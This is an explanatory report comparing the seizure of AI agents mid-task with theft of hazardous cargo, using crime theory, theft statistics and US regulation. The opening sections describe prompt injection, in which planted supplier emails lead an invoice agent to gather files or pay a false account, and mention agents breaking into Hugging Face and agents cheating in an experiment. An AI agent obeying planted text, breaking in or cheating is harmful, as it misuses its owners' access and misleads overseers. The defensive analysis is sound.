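# Protecting autonomous AI agents that hold dangerous capabilities from seizure during a task

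## What it means to seize an agent at work, and what a guardian does

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using other software, called tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies give agents passwords, payment rights and access to private records, and some of the underlying models could also help with serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. An outsider who takes over an agent during a task can use whatever access and capabilities it has. Carriers of explosives, fuels and toxic chemicals have long faced a similar problem. Once a load leaves the fences and guards of its home site, one driver may be its only protection for most of the trip. Automated vehicles would remove that driver, and agents already do much of their work with no person overseeing them.

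A truck is carrying drums of a toxic industrial chemical to a customer four hours away. The driver has the keys, the shipping papers and the dispatcher's phone number. He knows the road and stops once for fuel.

An AI agent at a manufacturing firm is halfway through processing a month of supplier invoices. It reads the shared mailbox, looks up each contract and pays what the firm owes, using a key that the payments system accepts. The employee who started the job is in a meeting.

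### Seizure and its kinds

An outsider seizes a vehicle or an agent by gaining use of it, or of what it carries, while it is operating. Emptying the chemical plant's warehouse overnight or copying a model from a developer's servers is theft, but not seizure in this sense. Seizure takes three forms, both on the road and in the firm's systems.

| Kind | The truck | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain theft: removing what the vehicle or agent carries and leaving its direction alone | Someone lifts drums off the trailer at the fuel stop, and the driver goes on with a short load | Someone copies the payments key from a log file, and the agent goes on with the invoices |
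| Hijacking: taking over the direction of the vehicle or agent | Someone forces the driver out and drives off, or makes him drive elsewhere | Someone plants instructions in a supplier's email, and the agent starts collecting contract files for the sender |
| Diversion: getting cargo or an action sent to the wrong party by deception, without force | Someone posing as the customer phones in a new address, and the driver delivers there | Someone posing as a supplier sends new bank details, and the agent pays a genuine invoice into the wrong account |

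Whether an agent has been hijacked or diverted depends on who sets its task. A driver who is misled into delivering to the wrong warehouse has only been diverted, because he is still doing his employer's job, whereas an agent that gathers files for a stranger has been hijacked. Deception can cause either one. An outsider who steers a vehicle by feeding it false satellite positions has hijacked it without using force. A driver can also detect theft by counting his drums, but copying a digital key leaves the original in place.

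Aviation law has already widened its definition of seizure in ways that are useful for agents. Under the *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (1970), signed at The Hague, a hijacker was a person "on board an aircraft in flight" who took control by force, threat or other intimidation. The *2010 Beijing Protocol* dropped the requirement to be on board, changed "in flight" to "in service", and added control "by any technological means". It came into force in 2018, according to *Attacks Against Aviation*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*. A person can now commit the offence from the ground, without intimidating anyone, by unlawfully exercising control. This fits agents because their attackers are usually somewhere else. "In service" fits too, because an agent waiting for a reply between two steps is still at work and can still be taken over. However, the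 offence concerns control of the aircraft, so it doesn't cover diversion, in which a load goes to the wrong recipient while the crew remains in command, and which therefore needs a separate term.

### How an agent works

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result, and adjusting until it finishes or needs a person.

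The model at the centre of the invoice agent takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, holds the instructions and limits, which are to settle this month's invoices and to ask before paying anything above a set amount. The harness passes the instructions to the model with a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open the next email. The harness checks the request against its rules, runs the tool, and adds the email's text to the model's next input. The model then requests the matching contract, compares the amounts, and requests a payment. The harness or the tool supplies the credential that the payments system requires, which is a password, key or token proving that its holder may act. The agent may also write a note to its memory to read later in the job or next month.

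*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that this process repeats. An agent may fetch tools and resources for the model many times in one job, and each pass can bring in text that the employee has never seen and that nobody at the firm wrote. The model reads this text in the same stream as its instructions and can mistake one for the other. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone plants instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

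An agent's other parts matter as much as its model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, counts every tool, outside data source and memory store as another place where an attacker can get in. Anthropic says that careful training of the model does not protect an agent with a badly configured harness or a tool that permits too much.

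### What an agent holds, and what its owner can take back

An agent may hold credentials, access to tools, and dangerous skills in the model itself. These differ in whether an outsider can steal them and how easily the owner can revoke them.

NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* explains that a fixed key or a bearer token does not prove who is using it, so anyone who gets hold of one can present it. Developers often leave such keys in configuration files and logs, and users hand agents their own logins. The owner has one strong remedy, revocation, which means cancelling a credential or permission so that it stops working. Cancelling a key at the system that accepts it disables every copy at once, including the thief's, and nothing comparable exists for a stolen drum. But somebody first has to learn of the theft. For that reason, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that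 expire when the job is complete, and the immediate withdrawal of any extra rights once a sub-task ends. How to manage credentials in practice is less settled, and Booth and colleagues include the issuing, updating and revoking of agents' keys among their open questions to industry.

A hijacker without the key to a tool can't take the agent's access elsewhere and can use the tool only through the agent. The invoice agent, for example, can send payments because the harness connects it to the payments program, so the hijacker has to get the agent to send them. This makes the agent a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into using that authority for him. The operator can disconnect the tool between steps, which stops further payments but doesn't reverse earlier ones. Anthropic, for instance, lets users set individual actions to run freely, to wait for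 approval, or not to run at all.

An owner can revoke a seized agent's credentials and tool access, but not a hazardous skill. A model that can find exploitable flaws in software has that ability because of its training, which, as Anthropic explains, shapes what a model knows as well as how it behaves. The operator can shut the agent down or filter its answers, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can close the outsider's account. These measures restrict use of the skill but leave it in the model. Retraining may weaken the skill, but it produces a new version and does not change copies of the old one on other people's machines. Nor can anyone recall attack software that a hijacked agent has already written and handed over. Restrictions on the skill therefore have to be in place before the seizure.

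### The guardian in crime theory

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979 that a crime needs a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet at a time and place with no capable guardian. They called this routine activity theory because people's daily routines largely determine how often those conditions coincide. For example, a house is an easier target when everyone who lives there is at work.

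Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) point out in *Deviant Machines* that Cohen and Felson took the supply of offenders as given and explained crime through targets and guardians. This makes the theory convenient for planning security, since a carrier can do little about the number of thieves but can choose whether the truck has a driver. Lemieux and Abouzeid also apply Felson's criteria for a suitable target to a leaked credential, which is valuable, weightless, and easy to see and reach. Drums of chemical are less suitable targets on almost every count, because they are heavy and few people would know what to do with them.

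A guardian must do more than be present. Reynald (2010), in *Guardians on Guardianship*, interviewed 255 residents of thirteen neighbourhoods in and around The Hague about suspicious events on their streets. Some were at home but paid no attention to what went on outside. Others saw trouble and ignored it, or kept watching without acting, which Reynald considers equally ineffective. Of those who would act, more would call the police than step in themselves, and many said their response depended on how serious the incident looked. From these answers, Reynald concluded that a capable guardian must be willing to supervise, able to detect potential offenders, and willing to intervene. Residents relied largely on familiarity for detection, since knowing what was normal let them tell what was out of place.

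The interviewees described what they would do about crime near their homes, so the interviews are better evidence of what a guardian's job involves than of how much crime each part of it prevents. The wider literature had the same weakness at the time. *Guardianship for crime prevention* (Hollis-Peel, Reynald and colleagues, 2011) found that evaluations of guardianship programmes supported the idea, but that there were no high-quality field tests.

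### Six functions

Reynald's householders rarely had to inspect a stranger's papers and could not make a stolen television useless to the thief, but both duties matter a good deal for dangerous cargo. Adding them to her stages, and dividing those stages slightly more finely, gives six functions.

1. Deterring. The sight of a driver leads an outsider to expect a witness or a fight. Reynald repeats Felson's example of a retired person whose presence at home may discourage burglary of the neighbours' houses too. An attacker in another country cannot see whether anyone is watching an agent, and may not care.

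2. Checking identity. The driver compares the person at the gate with the name on the shipping papers. The firm's systems can check a login or a digital signature, but a sentence inside a document carries no proof of who wrote it.

3. Noticing. A driver who knows the road spots the car that has been behind him since the fuel stop. The agent's operator has to pick one bad payment out of a stream of good ones, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

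4. Refusing. The driver will not unload at an address that is missing from his papers. In the invoice job a refusal can come from the model, the harness, the payments system or an employee whose approval the payment needs. NIST warns that people who see too many approval requests begin to click "allow" by reflex. A human is then present and refuses nothing.

5. Calling for help. The driver phones the dispatcher or the police, and the call is worth something only if they respond. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a failure of this kind in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's security software connected the early signs of the attack but did not rate them as serious enough to alert the staff on call. The guardian, in their analysis, was present but not capable.

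6. Denying use. The driver takes the key out of the ignition and keeps it. In general, use denial is design that makes a seized item useless without approval from elsewhere. A payments key that stops working after each job has this property, and a skill inside a copied model does not.

### How far the comparison goes

Transport can suggest hypotheses about agents, but each one needs testing on agents before anyone relies on it. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) use research on human crime this way, to choose which mechanisms to test in a simulated society of AI agents rather than to predict the results. Criminologists disagree about whether a theory in which offender and target meet in one place applies to computer networks, where there is no such place. The two don't have to be present at the same time either, because planted text can sit in a mailbox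 for weeks before an agent opens it.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told AI agents that a human auditor reviewed their shared chat. Routine activity theory would predict less misconduct under such a guardian. The agents instead doubled their posts about their own tasks, many of them reports of a faulty test, perhaps because a chat with an auditor looked like the proper place to report problems. Cheating did fall slightly, though the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory. The agents in this experiment, like those at Hugging Face, were the possible offenders. When an outsider seizes an agent, the outsider is the person to deter, and a warning addressed to the agent may never reach that person.

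If a firm relies on the model to refuse bad instructions, the model is both the guardian and the target. Thieves can fool or threaten a driver, but fooling one driver does not fool the next, whereas wording that gets past one copy of a model may get past many others. How much this difference matters depends on how seizures happen. If thieves mostly take loads by stealth or force, a driver's presence and attention are the functions to replace first, and an agent's owner should focus on monitoring. If they mostly lie to whoever hands the load over, a driver may add little protection, and the owner should focus on checking identity.

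## What theft records show about cargo in transit

Thieves who target road cargo use stealth, force and deception in proportions that vary widely between countries. The best international record covers radioactive material, for which governments have reported losses dating back to 1993. Figures for ordinary freight come mostly from insurers and from companies that sell theft data or tracking. Neither kind of record was designed to measure how much a driver adds to a load's safety, so this has to be inferred from where and how thieves struck.

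### The IAEA's count of radioactive thefts

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) Incident and Trafficking Database contains reports of nuclear and other radioactive material outside regulatory control, including material that was stolen, lost, dumped or shipped without permission. The totals the agency published in March 2026 cover 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Almost 55% of the 730 took place during authorised transport, and over the past decade the share was nearly 70%.

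Almost 55% of the 730 thefts, or about 400, happened during transport. NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry publication, reported that the material was still missing in more than 59% of those transport cases, which is about 240. Environment Africa Magazine (2026) mistook the number of transport thefts for the number unrecovered and described over 400 incidents as unresolved. The error is easy to make because NEI Magazine put "about 400 incidents" in brackets right after the words about the 59%. The previous year's figures rule out 400 unrecovered thefts. In its *Nuclear Security Review 2025*, the IAEA counted 196 unrecovered transport thefts up to the end of 2024. That number would have had to double within a year to reach 400, but thefts of every kind rose by only 57.

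| Period | Thefts and attempts | Share in transport | Share in transport, past decade | Transport thefts | Of those, unrecovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2023 | no figure | 52% | almost 65% | no figure | no figure |
| 1993–2024 | 673 | 53% | about 65% | about 357 | 196 |
| 1993–2025 | 730 | almost 55% | nearly 70% | about 400 | about 240 |

The top row comes from a 2024 IAEA press release, and the 65% in the second row comes from a 2025 IAEA release. The figures for transport thefts in the last two rows, and the final 240, are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

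"Unrecovered" here means the material was still missing when the state filed its report. Some of it has probably been found since without the records showing it, because states often don't file follow-up reports on weak sources. According to an older IAEA fact sheet (2019), most cases involving the two least dangerous categories have no follow-up report confirming recovery.

Transport's share of thefts may have risen because thefts elsewhere fell. Suppose thieves take ten sources a year from vehicles and ten from hospitals and factories. If better locks then halve the thefts from buildings, transport's share rises from 50% to 67%, even though the roads are no more dangerous. The published totals do not distinguish this from a real increase in thefts on the road.

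The IAEA estimates that 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material take place every year. About 400 thefts over 33 years is twelve a year, which gives a crude rate of one recorded theft for roughly every 1.65 million shipments. This assumes that traffic was as heavy in the 1990s as it is today and that states report every theft, and both assumptions probably understate the risk. The agency has also described the 20 million as packages. One truck can carry many packages, so in that case the risk per truck journey would be higher still.

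### Who reports, and who can check

Reporting is voluntary, and each participating state submits its cases through an official contact. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any incidents in 2025. They reported 236, compared with 147 from 32 states the year before. The IAEA attributes the increase mainly to states reporting older cases late.

The number of recorded incidents has changed before for reasons unrelated to theft. A change in one state's reporting practice produced a peak in 2006 and 2007. Reports of stray and dumped material rose between 2003 and 2005, as more borders and scrapyards were installing radiation detectors. In an older analysis, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, judged that many more incidents probably occur than anyone detects or reports, because countries differ in regulatory capacity, reporting habits and openness.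 Some countries with large holdings had reported few incidents.

Outsiders can do little to check any of this. Participating states have full access to the data, bodies such as INTERPOL have limited access, and everyone else works from a few pages of totals. When the journalist Tom Pashby asked the British government for its own submissions, the Home Office listed eight incidents (Pashby, 2026, *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015*). The year in these records is not always the year of the event. One of the eight incidents was the fatal poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko with polonium in 2006, which the Home Office had entered under 2016, possibly because the public inquiry into his death published its report that year.

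The public totals also don't show whether anyone was with the vehicle, the detail that matters most for guardianship. "During authorised transport" could cover both an armed robbery on a motorway and a gauge missing from a van outside a hotel.

### What the thieves took, and why

Most of the stolen or missing items are sealed sources, small capsules of radioactive material that sit inside industrial, medical or laboratory equipment. The IAEA ranks them by how badly they could injure someone, from Category 1, the most dangerous, to Category 5. A person close to an unshielded Category 1 source can receive a lethal dose within minutes. Even Category 5 sources could do some harm if misused.

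Most recent thefts involved weaker radioactive sources. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *ISCN Newsletter No.0346* (2025) breaks down the 20 thefts that states reported in 2024. Eighteen involved industrial sources in Categories 4 and 5, and ten of those remained missing. The other two involved Categories 2 and 3, and the authorities recovered both. Recovery rates for Categories 1 to 3 are also high in the longer record, because governments search hard for them. However, the newsletter also lists a Category 2 source, among the 2024 cases of unclear intent, that was still missing when its state filed the report.

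The industrial sources come mainly from devices used for inspecting welds and for construction and mining work. Crews carry many of these devices from site to site, which may partly explain why so many thefts happen on the road. A thief may want the equipment only for resale or scrap metal, and have no interest in the capsule inside.

Few incidents have a proven link to malicious use. The IAEA classes 359 of the 4,626 incidents, nearly 8%, as connected, or probably connected, with trafficking or malicious use. Most of these are trafficking, and about an eighth are fraud, such as selling harmless material as uranium. In JAEA's summary of the figures to the end of 2024, malicious use made up less than 2% of the 353 incidents then in this group, or at most seven cases in 32 years.

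Nearly 4% of thefts had a confirmed connection to trafficking, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), which would be fewer than 30 of the 730 thefts. But the IAEA fact sheet that Pashby quotes lists the intent behind 86.6% of thefts as undetermined, so the confirmed share is small partly because people seldom find out what a thief wanted. Police uncover many trafficking cases through sting operations, and nobody knows how many sales go unnoticed.

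The available evidence suggests that traffickers are motivated by money. Most plan badly and lack technical skill, although states have reported a few cases over the past decade with better-organised and better-funded offenders. Most of the potentially weapons-usable material intercepted was in gram quantities, and the last case involving kilograms was in 1994. Carriers can learn a good deal about opportunists from this record, but very little about capable groups that seek a dangerous load for its own sake, which security planners worry about most.

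### The 2013 cobalt-60 theft

One of the best-known thefts of a dangerous radioactive source happened with a driver present. In December 2013, a truck was taking an old radiotherapy machine containing a Category 1 cobalt-60 source from a hospital in Tijuana to a radioactive waste storage site. When the driver stopped to rest at a petrol station near Mexico City, armed men forced him out and drove the truck away. Searchers found the source two days later in a field, outside its protective shielding. Officials thought the thieves had wanted the truck and had not known what was on it.

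The driver could perform only one of the six guardian functions effectively, which was to call for help afterwards. His presence did not deter the men, and refusing would have put his life at risk. Nothing on the truck prevented them from using it. His call still mattered a great deal, because the authorities learned from it within hours that a lethal object was missing and roughly where to start looking. If thieves take an unattended load, the owner may not find out until the truck fails to arrive.

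The case also shows why a thief's ignorance of the cargo is a hazard in itself. A thief who knew what cobalt-60 does would have left the shielding closed. A thief can in principle learn of the danger from the driver, or from a label if the thief takes it seriously.

Thieves hijacked another truck carrying a radioactive source in Mexico in April 2021, according to a report from *The Independent* reproduced on the blog Law in Action. The authorities warned that hours or days of direct contact with the source could kill, and they could not rule out that the truck had reached Mexico City. These two notorious cases, both from Mexico, show that a lone, unarmed driver is weak protection against people with guns, but they can't establish how often drivers fail.

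### Ordinary freight in the United States and Canada

There are far more recorded thefts of ordinary freight than of radioactive material, and the records give more detail about how the thieves worked. CargoNet, a service of the insurance-data company Verisk, collects reports of cargo theft and related crime in the United States and Canada. Its figures for January to September appear in *Verisk* (2026), an article in the insurance trade publication Claims Journal.

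| January to September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 2,755 | 2,072 | down 25% |
| Estimated losses | about $517 million | $718.9 million | up 39% |
| Average value stolen, where documented | $261,115 | $448,456 | up 72% |

The loss figure for 2025 follows from the 39% increase. Losses grew even though incidents fell by a quarter, which suggests that thieves are choosing more valuable loads. In the third quarter of 2026 there were 19 thefts worth at least $1 million, up from nine a year earlier, and many involved expensive electronics or materials for data centres. Over the same period, thefts of food and drink fell from 178 to 94, and thefts of household goods fell from 95 to 49. Choosing loads this way usually requires knowing something about what is in the trailer before it leaves, and a driver's vigilance on the road does not protect that information.

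Thieves struck most often at warehouses and distribution centres, followed by truck stops. The cargo is standing still at both. A driver at a truck stop may be asleep in the cab or eating indoors, and a loaded trailer at a warehouse may have no driver at all, so much of the protection has to come from fences, cameras and the staff who release loads. The thefts were also concentrated in a few states. California, New Jersey and Texas accounted for 49.5% of the 547 thefts in the third quarter, with 182 in California alone.

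In a fictitious pickup, criminals pose as a genuine haulage company, or as a driver working for one, and the shipper loads the goods for them. Such schemes rose from 18% to roughly 25% in the third quarter of 2026. If that is a share of the quarter's 547 thefts, shippers handed over about 137 loads, and thieves took the remaining 410 or so by other means, presumably mostly by physically removing goods or trailers.

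This is diversion, and drivers are largely unable to guard against it. The clerk at the loading dock has to spot the deception, with a truck outside, paperwork that looks right and a schedule to keep. The honest driver who should have had the job is somewhere else, and in some schemes the driver who turns up is also honest and believes he is working for a real carrier. An attentive driver could still catch a false change of destination after loading, though the driver in the earlier chemical delivery example did not. But in perhaps a quarter of recent North American thefts, the identity check failed before the journey began.

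The invoice agent that pays a real bill into a false supplier's account is in much the same position as the dock clerk. Both have authority to release something valuable and act on a claim about identity that arrives with the request. Checking that claim by calling a number already on file would help more than watching either of them more closely, since a watcher may see the same convincing paperwork.

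### Hijackings and insiders

Elsewhere thieves confront drivers far more often. Hijacking was the most common type of cargo theft in 2025, according to a joint report by BSI, the British standards body, and TT Club, a freight insurer. Overhaul, a company that monitors freight in transit, found violence in 82% of cargo thefts in Mexico that year.

This difference from the United States and Canada affects what removing the driver from the truck would achieve. It would change little where thieves mostly take parked trailers or deceive dock clerks, because the driver is absent from many of those thefts. Where thieves mostly use force, they threaten the driver. Removing him would spare him that danger, but it would also make the theft easier and less legally risky, since thieves would no longer have to attack someone.

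The 82% could mean that drivers do little to prevent theft, since each of those thefts went ahead with a person present. But thieves who could take loads quietly would have no reason to bring weapons, so the violence also suggests that drivers are an obstacle. If so, many would-be thieves may give up because they lack the nerve for a robbery, and the figures would not include them. The data are compatible with both readings. Drivers probably do deter some opportunists, since an unattended truck is plainly easier to rob, but the Mexican figures don't measure how many.

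Insiders played a part in 22% of the incidents in the BSI and TT Club figures. These are people with legitimate access, such as warehouse workers, dispatchers or drivers, who steal or help outsiders steal. They can tell thieves what a trailer contains and where it will stop. They also defeat several guardian functions at once, because their identities are genuine, their presence looks normal, and they can choose not to notice or report anything.

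Removing the driver eliminates one possible insider but leaves the dispatcher and the warehouse staff. It also adds the people who run the vehicle's software and remote controls, any one of whom might have access to a whole fleet. The 22% figure covers insiders of every kind, so it is not enough to tell whether removing drivers would reduce theft. Even a figure for drivers alone would have to be compared with the number of thefts that honest drivers prevent.

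### Why shares of thefts are not measures of risk

All of these datasets count thefts but not trips, so they cannot give the risk of a trip. In the Mexican data, for example, 82% of thefts were violent. Suppose, for simplicity, that a driver was present at all of the violent thefts and none of the others. Whether attended loads are safer then depends on how often drivers stay with their loads, which nobody publishes. If they stay with 98% of loads, the other 2% suffer 18% of the thefts, and an unattended load is about eleven times as likely to be robbed as an attended one. If they stay with only 60%, an attended load is about three times as likely to be robbed as an unattended one.

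Even with that number, a simple comparison could mislead because carriers do not assign guards at random. They send escorts with valuable loads and on dangerous roads, where thefts would be frequent anyway, so guarded trips can look more dangerous than unguarded ones. Conversely, if drivers leave their trucks only inside secure yards, leaving a truck unattended will look safe because of the yards' security.

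Comparisons between countries have the same weakness, and reporting also differs. Mexico and the United States differ in policing, roads, organised crime and insurance practice, all of which affect how thieves work and which thefts are recorded. A quiet theft of a few boxes may go unreported when a robbery at gunpoint would not, which would raise the recorded share of violent thefts. The organisations also count different things. For example, the IAEA includes attempts, and CargoNet includes supply chain crimes other than the theft of a full load.

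A fair test would compare trips that match in cargo, route, hour and parking, and differ only in whether a guardian was there. No existing dataset allows this comparison, and Hollis-Peel and colleagues found the same gap in research on guardianship generally. A trial is hardly practical for radioactive material, which has one recorded theft per 1.65 million shipments. A rough calculation suggests that researchers would need nearly 40 million shipments in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the risk, and the two groups together would take almost four years of the world's traffic. Thefts of ordinary freight are common enough that a large carrier or insurer might be able to make the comparison by recording when the driver was with the load on every trip, including those without a theft.

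## How removing the guardian changes the risk

American law defines when a dangerous load counts as guarded and what the guard must be able to do. Regulators wrote these rules for trucks with drivers, so the rules are a good guide to the work that a person or device would have to take over in a driverless truck.

### What an attendant must do

Section 397.5 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires someone to stay with trucks that carry hazardous materials. It covers carriers whose vehicles must display hazard markings or placards, according to the government's online edition of the code, eCFR's *Title 49* (2026). J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, reproduces the full text in *§397.5 Attendance and surveillance of motor vehicles* (2026). The rule is strictest for the more dangerous explosives, which the driver or a qualified representative of the carrier must attend at all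 times. The main exceptions are for trucks on the premises of the carrier, shipper or customer, or in a "safe haven", a parking area that a public authority has approved in writing for unattended explosives. Even then, whoever has custody must know what the load is and what to do in an emergency, and must keep the truck in view unless it is in a safe haven.

A person attends a truck by being on it, awake and outside the sleeper berth, or by being within 100 feet with a clear view of it. A qualified representative must also have the carrier's appointment to attend the vehicle, know what hazardous materials are in it, have had instruction in emergency procedures, and have the authority and means to move it. By this standard, an employee who starts an AI agent on a job and then goes into a meeting is not attending the agent, even if she knows the job well, because she can't see what it is doing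 or step in.

For other hazardous materials, the driver must attend the truck only while it is on a public road or the shoulder, except when his duties take him away from it. In 1997 the Federal Highway Administration, which then regulated truck safety, explained that once such a truck is off the public road, the driver need not stay within 100 feet or keep it in sight. Section 397.5 does not stop a driver from leaving a load of toxic chemicals in a private truck park while he eats indoors. It would therefore be wrong to compare a driverless truck with one that is always guarded, because the law never required that for most hazardous loads.

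According to the 1997 answers, the purpose of attendance is to have someone who can respond immediately in an emergency. Video monitors are acceptable only if someone watches them continuously from within 100 feet, has an unobstructed view of the truck, and can go to it at once, so a control room in another city would not qualify. A fuel-stop employee who is able to do the job can act as the attendant, so a carrier could in principle station people at a driverless truck's stops. Attending the truck on the open road is much harder. At 60 miles per hour a following car covers 100 feet in little more than a second, so an escort close enough to meet the definition would be too close for safety.

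A separate rule in part 177 of the same title covers loading and unloading. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 177.834* (2012) requires a qualified person to attend a cargo tank throughout loading, and J. J. Keller's *Attendance* (2025) describes the same duty for unloading, although the carrier's responsibility for it ends under specified conditions. Staff at a chemical plant could attend a driverless tanker, but a small customer who relies on the driver to supervise the delivery would have to find someone else.

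Of the six guardian functions, these rules deal mainly with noticing and responding. Section 397.5 does not mention theft or require the attendant to check anyone's identity, resist a thief or disable the truck. The government addressed deliberate attacks separately, after those of September 2001. A rule issued in March 2003 requires companies that ship or carry materials that "present significant security threats" to write and follow a security plan and give their staff in-depth security training.

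### The December 2025 notice

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US Department of Transportation agency that writes the rules for hazardous cargo, has begun to consider what should happen to these duties when nobody is aboard. Its *Hazardous Materials* (2025) is an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks questions before drafting a rule. The notice covers trucks, trains, ships and drones. Two of its 57 numbered questions are mainly about security, and one mentions attendance.

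One security question is whether to change which loads need a security plan. The requirement now depends on the type and quantity of material, and many automated vehicles, such as delivery drones, may carry too little to need a plan. But PHMSA suggests that automation itself, including its exposure to cyberattack, could make some loads a significant threat. A rule based on that concern would be new in making the duty to plan depend on the vehicle as well as the cargo. The other security question is how the agency should account for cybersecurity and whom it should consult, which suggests that its thinking is at an early stage.

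PHMSA lists attendance in brackets, with loading and incident reporting, as an example of a requirement that automation might make harder to meet. It does not ask whether a remote observer could count as an attendant, or how quickly help would have to arrive. One reason may be that section 397.5 belongs to a sister agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), and is outside the regulations the notice would revise. Both agencies would have to act before an explosives truck could legally travel without an attendant, and neither has proposed how to allow it.

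FMCSA asked in 2019 whether it should restrict or prohibit hazardous cargo in fully automated trucks. Most respondents favoured restrictions, and the agency is still considering the question. Companies can also ask PHMSA for a special permit that exempts them from particular rules. By November 2025, PHMSA had received two such applications for automated transport, both for delivering consumer products by drone.

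### Objections from states and firefighters

In *Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Hazardous Materials* (March 2026), ten attorneys general, from nine states and the District of Columbia, urge PHMSA to halt its plan until automated transport of ordinary goods has proved reliable. If the agency goes ahead, they want every automated truck with a hazardous load to carry a person who can take control in a malfunction and talk to emergency crews. They also suggest listing which materials may and may not travel in automated vehicles.

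Their main concern is accidents, where a trained driver can tell firefighters what is leaking, which way the wind is blowing and whether there is a stream nearby. On security, they ask for plans that cover physical interference, cyberattack and loss of connection, and that specify who will protect a load if the truck breaks down somewhere remote. The breakdown matters most for the attendance rule, because section 397.5 now requires a driver to stay with a truck stranded on a shoulder. Without a driver, the truck may be an hour or more from anyone the carrier can send.

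The attorneys general draw on comments that the International Association of Fire Fighters, a union, sent to PHMSA in 2018. The union wanted a strong safety record with non-hazardous cargo before the government considered anything else. According to PHMSA, it also argued that automated vehicles should never carry the materials in the two federal placarding tables in amounts that require placards. The National Tank Truck Carriers, an industry group, asked instead for performance standards requiring automated vehicles to be as safe as human drivers. The attorneys general reject that approach for now and want detailed, enforceable rules, because the industry has no history of meeting any accepted standard.

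A good record with ordinary freight would show that automated trucks seldom crash. It would be much weaker evidence that they can resist attackers, who will make more effort to steal explosives than ordinary goods. But thieves do target ordinary freight, so a trial period could produce useful evidence on theft if carriers recorded theft attempts as carefully as collisions.

California has taken the most cautious approach. Since April 2018 it has banned automated vehicles carrying hazardous materials from public roads, for both testing and commercial use, with very limited exceptions. As of March 2026 the state was preparing to allow heavy automated trucks for the first time while keeping the ban on hazardous cargo.

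### Federal policy since the notice

The U.S. Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles, *America Leads* (2026), on 3 September 2026. Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy creates no binding duties. On hazardous cargo, it mainly confirms that PHMSA is reviewing its rules, including those on security plans, for vehicles with no person aboard. Lockridge (2026) reports in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* that FMCSA had planned to propose operating rules for automated trucks in August but had not done so when the strategy came out. FMCSA is also working on procedures for police and firefighters who have to deal with a driverless truck.

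In October FMCSA gave driverless trucks a five-year exemption that lets them use flashing beacons in place of the warning triangles a driver sets out after a breakdown (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles with flashing*). An association of owner-operator truckers questioned whether the beacons are safe enough. Later that month, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) described federal policy as moving from limited deployments towards broader use. No proposed rule on driverless hazardous loads appears to have followed by then. A beacon can do the easy part of the driver's roadside job, which is warning traffic, but it can't recognise a thief or move the truck.

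### Why the risk might fall

In a driverless truck, thieves have nobody to threaten into handing over the keys, driving elsewhere or revealing the destination. The men who took the cobalt-60 truck in Mexico only had to frighten one person out of his cab. There is also no driver to kidnap or bribe, although insiders elsewhere in the company remain. The most certain gain is the safety of drivers, because a robbery can no longer injure them.

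A driverless truck would also spend less time parked. US rules generally limit truck drivers to eleven hours of driving before they must take ten hours off. A 1,000-mile trip at an average of 50 miles per hour takes twenty hours of driving, so a lone driver has to stop for ten hours, a third of the total journey time. An automated truck would need to stop only for fuel, inspections and faults. This could remove many opportunities for theft at truck stops, though not at warehouses.

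Eliminating rest stops helps most when the law would let a driver leave the truck unattended, so the benefit is probably smaller for explosives. A driver asleep in his berth does not count as attending the load, and he can't park beside a restaurant to watch it, because a separate rule keeps these trucks 300 feet from occupied buildings. Long trips already need a second qualified person or an approved place to stop.

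Automation might also prevent many accidents. Devoid, Middendorf and Wass (2019) read descriptions of ten years of serious incidents that happened while hazardous materials were in transit, and judged whether an automated vehicle could have prevented each one. Their draft report for PHMSA is titled *Hazardous Material Transport with Unmanned Systems*.

| Mode | Serious incidents | With a human cause | Potentially preventable |
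|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,529 | 1,942 | 1,910 |
| Rail | 370 | 66 | 142 |
| Air | 52 | 18 | 4 |
| Water | 7 | 2 | 4 |

By this count, about 75% of the road incidents were potentially preventable. Devoid and colleagues call the judgements subjective, and they assume that automated vehicles will perform as well as their developers intend. They also expect new hazards to increase the number of major incidents in the near term unless someone identifies and controls those hazards first.

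The report sorts causes into human failure, mechanical failure, the container, the weather and deliberate breaches of shipping rules, with no category for robbery or attack, so it doesn't measure theft. Fewer crashes would leave fewer loads stranded by the road, which would help security a little. But a truck could easily become both safer in traffic and easier to steal, and a regulator who looked only at incident reports would notice the improvement in safety but not the greater risk of theft.

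### Why the risk might rise

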